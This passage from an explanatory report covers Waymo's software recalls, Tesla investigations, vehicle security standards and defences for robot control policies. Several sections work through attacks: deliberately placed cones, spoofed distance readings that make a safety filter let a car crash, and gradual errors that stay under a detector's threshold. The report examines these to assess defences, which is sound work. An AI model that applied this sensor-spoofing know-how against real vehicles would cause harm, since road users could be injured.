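The main figures also combine all software versions since the driverless service began, so a fault that lasts two months has little effect on the total. The rates leave out dangerous mistakes that do not cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions in its recalls over school buses and closed freeway lanes, so those incidents do not count towards its crash rates.

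### The school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The Austin school district also reported several Waymo cars passing its buses that school year.

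Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. In the US, a recall is a formal procedure for correcting a safety defect, and for a robotaxi it can consist entirely of a software update. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the defect to software it released on 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September.

The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo found no earlier cases of this behaviour. Testing the feature before the release would therefore have missed the fault, which appeared only in combination with the new prediction method.

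In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed the bus. Waymo received 12 traffic citations related to the fault. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated every affected car so that staying put for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. It filed the recall on 10 December.

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time because of human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

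Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The driving software had made the right decision until the worker gave it false information, so the November update could have prevented this incident only if it had also changed how the car used remote workers' answers. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also investigating an incident two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

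On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. According to the regulator's filing, quoted by Bot Mutiny, "a majority" of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025. The total number is not public. Waymo says it has received no citations for such incidents since March. NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

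The fix may have made each encounter with a bus safer even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas NHTSA's original investigation stayed open for almost a year after the update. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it, and how many of the later incidents had another cause, such as a wrong answer from a remote worker.

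### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

In May 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because of a fault on flooded roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to the NHTSA data in *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Waymo had no permanent fix at first, so it restricted where the cars could drive.

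Incidents in freeway construction zones led to two more recalls. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated July, describes 13 cases in which its cars entered such zones. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo blamed software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

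The company suspended or restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, and all 3,871 affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones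 where people were working. Waymo soon suspended freeway rides nationwide.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. The first concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had suspended freeway driving as an interim fix while it worked on a permanent one. The second concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer and it collided. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests that the car did not retain the command once the officer was out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

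Rivers says the filings list 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report of 3,871, the number in the earlier construction-zone filing.

### Repeatable faults and possible attacks

None of these incidents was an attack. Waymo attributed the recalls to its own software, and a remote worker's mistake led to the January incident in Austin.

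Public records rarely show whether optimisation caused a fault. In the school-bus and construction-zone filings, Waymo describes software that gave one aim too much priority over another. A policy trained with badly chosen reward weights could make this mistake, but so could a hand-written rule. Waymo does not say in the filings which parts of the software were trained on data, or what score the training maximised. The rise in incidents after the August release shows that an update introduced a fault, but many kinds of update could have done so.

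The records show that a fleet can have a good average and still repeat the same failure. Robotaxis in a fleet share much of their software, so they can repeat each other's mistakes more readily than human drivers, whose habits differ. Seven cars drove between the same kind of cones in one day, each making much the same error. Recalls have also grown with the service, from 672 vehicles in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) to 1,212 in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) and 4,488 in November 2026. In both of the earlier filings, Waymo estimated that every recalled vehicle had the defect.

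Suppose an arrangement of cones makes a robotaxi crash and injure somebody nine times in ten, but a car encounters it only once in 10 million miles. The fault would add 0.09 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.76, still about 80% below the human benchmark. But a person who learned of the fault and set out the cones on purpose could cause a crash in nine attempts out of ten, without access to the software. The attacker might get the first clue from news reports or recall filings. A recall that fixes the fault removes this opportunity, but it may remain if the recall fixes only some of the causes.

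### Interference by the public

In July 2023, activists from the San Francisco group Safe Street Rebel disabled robotaxis from Waymo and its rival Cruise, which General Motors owned, using only traffic cones. They put a cone on the bonnet of a stationary car, and the car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone.

This is the clearest known case of people using a deployed car's caution against it, as in the simulated attacks with boxes and parked bicycles. It was a denial of service, because the car could not continue its journey but did not crash. It doesn't demonstrate a flaw in a learned policy, since a hand-written safety rule could have caused the stop. Stopping is also a sensible response to an unknown object on the bonnet, so a company that removed this behaviour might make its cars less safe.

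Other interference has been ordinary vandalism, which damaged the cars without exploiting the way they drive. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo car in February 2024, and people set fire to several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025.

There is no well-documented case of anyone maliciously using an adversarial patch, false sensor signals or planned hostile driving to make a deployed robotaxi crash. The attacks on real vehicle sensors described earlier were experiments. But such an attack could go unnoticed. US rules require companies to report crashes, so an attack that only makes a car brake for a false obstacle might never be reported. After a crash, investigators would look for a pattern on the road or a light aimed at a camera only if they suspected an attack.

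### Investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has also investigated Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver must supervise in privately owned cars. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In October 2025 it opened a second investigation, into about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports that cars had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes.

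The second investigation covered about a thousand times as many vehicles as the query into Waymo's school-bus fix, but this reflects the number of cars with the software more than the frequency of the fault. The human driver also makes the cause harder to establish, because NHTSA has to consider whether the driver had enough warning and time to intervene. A low crash rate could come from good software or from drivers correcting its mistakes, so it would not be directly comparable with Waymo's driverless rate.

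Neither Tesla investigation began with a suspected attack. One concerns crashes in poor visibility. An attacker could partly imitate those conditions, for instance by shining a bright light at a camera, but the investigation does not establish that such an attack would work.

### What the safety and security rules require

UN Regulation 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life. Before a new type of vehicle can go on sale, the manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and test whether the protection works. It must also monitor vehicles on the road for new attacks. The European Union and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not, so it does not bind Waymo's US service. The US regulator, NHTSA, relies largely on its power to investigate defects and require recalls.

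The international standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do such a threat analysis. Engineers first identify what needs protection, such as the accuracy of a distance measurement, and how somebody might compromise it. They then rate the possible harm and the feasibility of each attack. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attacker would need. They combine the ratings into a level of risk and decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept it.

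Striped patterns that fool stereo cameras could cause a needless emergency stop and a rear-end collision. An attacker would have easy access on a public road and might need only paint or a projector. The attacker would also need some knowledge of the camera to choose the right stripe spacing, which would lower the feasibility rating.

A third standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that occur when every component works as designed. Engineers must look for the circumstances that set off such hazards, called triggering conditions, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but leaves security attacks to ISO/SAE 21434.

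A misleading road pattern can therefore fall under either standard, depending on how it got there. Evenly spaced fence posts, which can also fool a stereo camera, are a triggering condition under ISO 21448. If somebody paints a similar pattern to make cars brake, it is a threat under ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155. On paper, these rules cover both cases. Regulation 155 lists the manipulation of sensor data among its example threats and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor.

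In practice, the security and safety teams could still both leave the pattern unaddressed. A security team that looks mainly for unauthorised access to the car's electronics would find none, because the camera records a real object. A safety team could find the weakness but accept the risk because such patterns rarely occur by chance in the wrong place. That estimate doesn't account for an attacker, who would choose where to put the pattern. None of the three documents prescribes a specific test for misleading road patterns, so protection depends largely on whether the safety team passes the weaknesses it finds to the security team, and whether the security team then assesses how easily somebody could trigger them on purpose.

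## Tests of defences

Engineers can defend a control policy by training it against attacks, proving limits on its behaviour, overriding its commands while the machine is running, or checking the machine's sensors against each other. Each approach has worked in some tests, but a defence that stops the attacks its designers expected may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

### Adversarial training

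Adversarial training minimises a network's average error after an attacker has disturbed each training example as harmfully as the budget ε allows:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the correct output and $L$ is the error. For a policy that acts over many steps, training becomes a two-player game. The program freezes the policy and trains an attacker against it, then freezes the attacker and trains the policy on runs that the attacker disturbs. It then repeats both steps.

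Training against an attacker can easily fail if the attacker is too strong at the start, because the policy earns too little reward to learn from. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues let simulated robots learn the undisturbed task first, then attacked them increasingly often. Without this gradual increase, training had trouble settling on a good policy. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength of each attack to the robot's situation, because a disturbance that is harmless in one state can make the task impossible in another. With moderate settings, the policies withstood a wide range of disturbances and kept their ordinary performance.

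A smoothness penalty does not need a second player. It adds this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\varepsilon}D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how differently the policy acts when it receives the false state $\tilde s$ instead of the true state $s$. The penalty gives little protection if the weight λ is too low, and the policy hardly responds to its sensors if λ is too high. The regularisation that Young and Pugeault used against chaotic motion is related, but it penalises differences between imagined futures.

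Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, defended policies against an attacker who alters the motor commands. They did not train a separate attacker. They trained a network to estimate the return on the assumption that the worst permitted disturbance δ will alter every later action:

$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

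where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. The policy then learns to increase a weighted sum of this estimate and the ordinary one. When the two estimates call for opposite changes to the policy, the program removes the conflicting part of each.

The table shows the average reward without an attack, then the reward under the most damaging of four attacks. The two-player column shows the better result of two older methods.

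| Task | Ordinary training | Two-player training | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

The older methods ruined the ant's performance when it was not under attack. The 2025 method beat ordinary training on every task, both with and without an attack, but its policies still lost between 54% and 75% of their reward under attack, and the half-cheetah's improvement under attack is smaller than the margin of error. None of the four attacks used a learned attacker like the one that made the simulated ant walk backwards, so the true worst-case reward may be lower.

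### What adversarial training did to real robots

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. A network converts 541 lidar distances into one of seven movement commands. After standard training, the robot completed all seven test scenarios, but the researchers found a lidar reading that made the network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead.

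Researchers retrained a control network so that it would never choose a forward command when the lidar showed an obstacle within 20 centimetres. They tested three levels of this rule. Level 1 applied if three neighbouring laser rays were that short. Level 2 required only one short ray, and level 3 also covered a wider range of readings from the other rays. The training method guarantees that the network obeys the rule for every reading the rule covers.

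| Training | Correct commands on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while moving forwards, in situations close to those where the rule forbids doing so. The level 1 robot failed in a narrow hallway and while going around boxes. With seven scenarios, chance could explain the difference between levels 1 and 2 but not the collapse at level 3.

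A second network recognised the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. It made two consequential mistakes after standard training and two after adversarial training with a budget of one brightness step out of 255. After training with a budget of two steps, a change people still cannot see, it made 18. Training with the one-step budget therefore did not add consequential mistakes, though it offered little protection.

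A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, testing 456 models with larger networks and newer training methods. Most cars with standard training completed all 200 simulated drives in summer and winter conditions, but after adversarial training with a large budget, no model could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the cars drive worse in autumn and at night, conditions absent from the training data. The researchers concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the improvements from the newer methods by an order of magnitude.

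The researchers' gesture results are more encouraging. After standard training, the largest network, a vision transformer, recognised 85.9% of ordinary test images and 20.8% of validation images under attack. After adversarial training that also disturbed the network's parameters, it recognised 88.9% of the ordinary images and 89.7% of those under attack. The best model with standard training was only about five points more accurate than the adversarially trained transformer on ordinary images, and it was almost defenceless under attack. The researchers measured robustness with a fairly simple gradient attack, and a stronger one might reduce accuracy further.

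Walking robots have fared better. The repaired ANYmal kept its ordinary performance, and the real Unitree G1 crossed ordinary terrain more often after training against an attacker. One possible reason, which none of these studies tested, is that the walking policies had more training data. They trained in simulators that could supply as many runs as needed, whereas the follower robot's lidar network learned from 2,705 scans.

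### Certification

Certification aims to prove that no disturbance within stated limits can make the machine fail. The program starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state. For all states $x$ in the box, it computes linear lower and upper bounds on the policy's output:

$$\underline W x+\underline b\;\le\;\pi(x)\;\le\;\overline W x+\overline b$$

It puts these bounds into the machine's equations of motion and obtains a new box that contains every possible next state. Then it repeats the calculation from the new box. If no box touches an unsafe region before the last step, the machine is safe for that many steps. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the box may include states the machine can never reach.

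The boxes tend to grow too large. Suppose the next state is $x+u$ and the policy's command is $u=-x/2$, so the true state halves at every step. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that adds these two ranges gets a next state between −1.5 and 1.5, because it ignores that a positive $x$ always produces a negative command. After ten steps, the true state is within 0.001 of zero, but the program's bound has grown to about 58.

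Rotation causes a similar error even when the program handles the command correctly. The smallest upright box that holds a square turned by 45° is 41% wider than the square. After ten such turns, with a new upright box each time, the bound is 32 times too wide.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this growth by expressing later states in terms of the starting state, which preserves the connections between steps. Where a bound is still too loose, their program, CLIPPER, splits the region and checks the parts separately. They tested it on 12 benchmark problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. In four of these, the property to be proved was false. CLIPPER certified six of the other eight. These are some of the results:

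| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 seconds |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 seconds |
| Navigation | 4 | 30 | 865 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not certified |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not certified |

None of the five other programs in the comparison certified the docking or quadrotor problem either. Docking has only four variables, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle. The ANYmal competition policy takes hundreds of numbers as input and acts 50 times a second, so even if a program could handle it, certifying 50 steps would cover only one second of walking.

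The policy must also be small enough to verify directly. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions of neurons intractable. It instead certifies a small tracking controller that keeps the machine close to the large planner's path.

In theory, the number of steps is an even greater obstacle to certification than the size of the network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies whether repeatedly applying a network only four neurons wide can lead to a forbidden region. As the limit on repetitions is relaxed, the problem goes from easy to undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it in every case. These are worst-case results, so particular controllers may be much easier to certify.

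A certificate covers only the equations, starting states and disturbances in the proof. Akinwande and colleagues approximated continuous motion as a series of discrete steps, so their certificates do not automatically apply to the machine's continuous motion. For a policy that uses a camera, a proof would also need a mathematical description of every image the camera might record. Without that description, the certificate does not cover adversarial patches.

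### Runtime safety filters

A runtime safety filter corrects unsafe commands without changing the policy. Many filters use a control barrier function, $h$, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The usual condition, which Or (2026) gives in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, is

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. The machine may approach the edge of the safe region, but it must do so more and more slowly. If the policy's command breaks this condition, the filter substitutes the closest command that satisfies it.

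Suppose that a car is travelling at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $d$. It can brake at up to $b$ and should stop at least $m$ metres short. A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after full braking:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}-m$$

The distance falls at rate $v$, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration $a$, so $\dot h=-v-va/b$. Putting this into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

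$$a\le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

Suppose the speed is 10 metres per second, $b$ is 4 metres per second squared, $m$ is 2.5 metres and α is 1 per second. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

| Distance | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m | 20 m | +4 m/s² | Passes the command |
| 25 m | 10 m | 0 | Holds the speed |
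| 20 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² | Brakes moderately |
| 15 m | 0 | −4 m/s² | Brakes fully |

Now suppose the obstacle is 15 metres away but an attacker adds 10 metres to every distance reading. The filter calculates that $h$ is 10 metres and lets the car hold its speed, although only full braking would keep it outside the margin. As the car gets closer, the filter brakes gradually to stop it 2.5 metres before the obstacle's apparent position. If the policy keeps commanding a higher speed than the filter allows, the car hits the real obstacle at about 24 kilometres per hour. With correct readings, the car would have stopped 2.5 metres before the obstacle.

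The filter's mathematics is correct, but false sensor readings lead it to use a state the machine is not in. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) notes that this kind of filter usually requires the machine's actual state. Filters can also fail with accurate sensors. In Bao and colleagues' attack on a humanoid's arm, an ordinary task first moved the arm into a position from which the filter had no safe way out.

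### Redundant sensors and attack detection

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) proposes a filter that must satisfy the barrier condition for every plausible state, meaning every state consistent with the readings and the assumed number of attacked sensors. If the car has two distance sensors that read 15 and 25 metres, and either might be false, the filter must allow for an obstacle at 15 metres and brake fully. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extends the idea to sensors with ordinary noise by enlarging the set of plausible states, and demonstrates it on a drone.

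This protects the car from an attacker who hides an obstacle, but the attacker can still invent one. If the road is clear for 35 metres and the attacker makes one sensor read 15 metres, the car must again brake fully. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote settles the disagreement if the attacker can corrupt only one sensor. An attacker who knows about the vote will look for a way to corrupt two at once. Three stereo cameras may all be vulnerable to striped patterns, so a lidar or radar would add more protection than another camera.

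An attack detector raises an alarm when the readings look wrong, but an attacker who knows its threshold can stay just below it. If the alarm goes off when two sensors differ by more than a metre, the attacker can add 0.9 metres to one of them. With the filter above, the car then stops 1.6 metres from the obstacle instead of 2.5, so the detector has limited the damage. A detector that checks only for sudden jumps is much weaker. If it tolerates a jump of 0.6 metres between readings, an attacker can add 0.5 metres each time and build up a 10-metre error in 20 readings. The coding agents that attacked the simulated Unitree G1 similarly increased its false tilt gradually.

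In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes of state that would lead simulated robots and aircraft to fail. They trained a detector on these examples to recognise dangerous states, and a backup policy to return the machine to states that the detector labels safe. Across 20 policies, the defence succeeded against 83% to 100% of attacks.

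The detector was trained on attacks against the unprotected policies. An attacker who knows about the detector would instead search for states that it wrongly labels safe. The attacker could also try to stop the machine from doing its job by triggering false alarms, since the backup policy only keeps the machine safe.

Some attacks avoid the sensors. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls other agents that have no direct part in the victim's task. Existing detection methods and defences based on added noise did not address this attack. Retraining the victim gave no lasting protection, because its robustness collapsed when the researchers retrained the attackers.

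### Tests by an attacker who knows the defence

Testing a defence with old attacks shows only whether those attacks still work. A defence can stop a particular search without removing the weakness. For example, a defence that flattens the slope of the policy's output can leave a gradient attack without a useful gradient, but a different search may still find the dangerous disturbance. A fair test therefore needs new attackers trained against the defended policy.

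Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on eight training methods. For every method and task, they trained 2,328 attackers of three types, each with different settings. They give 30, 50 and 216 as examples of the numbers used in earlier studies. The table shows four of the methods, with the reward before the attack and under the most damaging type:

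| Training method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| WocaR with smoothness penalty | 4,786 → 4,397 | 3,147 → 1,151 | 4,800 → 4,444 |
| Smoothness penalty alone | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| Smoothness penalty, adjustable weight | 4,983 → 4,802 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 5,763 → 3,866 |

WocaR trains a policy to prefer actions with a high worst-case return, but under attack the half-cheetah still lost all its reward and the walker lost 97%. WocaR estimates the worst case without running any attacks during training, and one possible explanation for the losses is that this estimate was too optimistic. The smoothness penalty alone protected the half-cheetah fairly well but not the walker, so a defence's success on one body is weak evidence that it will work on another.

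In the last method, the program raises the penalty's weight whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen limit. With the limit set at 20%, the hopper still lost more than half its reward. Testing against only one type of attacker can also be misleading. With a different new method, the walker scored 3,108 points against one type and 1,603 against a second.

The figures are probably better than a typical user would get, because Andam and colleagues trained many versions of each policy, discarded those that did poorly in a preliminary attack, and reported the one that performed best in the full test. Results also varied widely between runs.

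Such tests take a lot of computing time. Training a policy took two to three hours, but testing one method on one task took about 1,382 processor-hours. A small laboratory may not have the computing power to test every new defence this way, while a determined attacker needs to find only one attack that works.

### What the defences cost in performance

The effect of adversarial training on ordinary performance depends heavily on the method. Two-player training reduced the ant's ordinary reward by 87%, whereas the method by Nie and colleagues increased it. For linear machines, Lee and colleagues derived bounds showing that protection reduces ordinary performance more when the actuators or sensors are weak. No comparable bounds exist for the robots in these experiments, so engineers have to measure the effect on each machine.

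Certified training has usually reduced performance. In the 2022 study by Lechner and colleagues, enlarging the lidar network to about 16 times its original size raised its accuracy at safety level 1 to only 78.7%, compared with 85.2% for a network of the same size trained without the safety rule. Certifying a finished policy does not change its behaviour, but it restricts engineers to policies small enough to certify.

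The main drawback of a safety filter is delay. In the braking example, full braking from 15 metres would be enough, but the filter prevents the car from accelerating at 25 metres. A higher α would let the car keep its speed for longer and then brake harder. The delay can be small when the policy often makes mistakes. The geometric check that Hu and colleagues added to the driving planner VAD prevented collisions with almost no effect on the distance driven. A filter that allows for every plausible state causes more delay because it must always assume the worst one.

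Detectors reduce performance through false alarms. A detector that checks the sensors 20 times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will interrupt the machine about every eight minutes. This would be intolerable in a robotaxi that brakes at every alarm, and would endanger the cars behind it. Raising the detection threshold makes false alarms rarer, but also lets an attacker introduce a larger error undetected.
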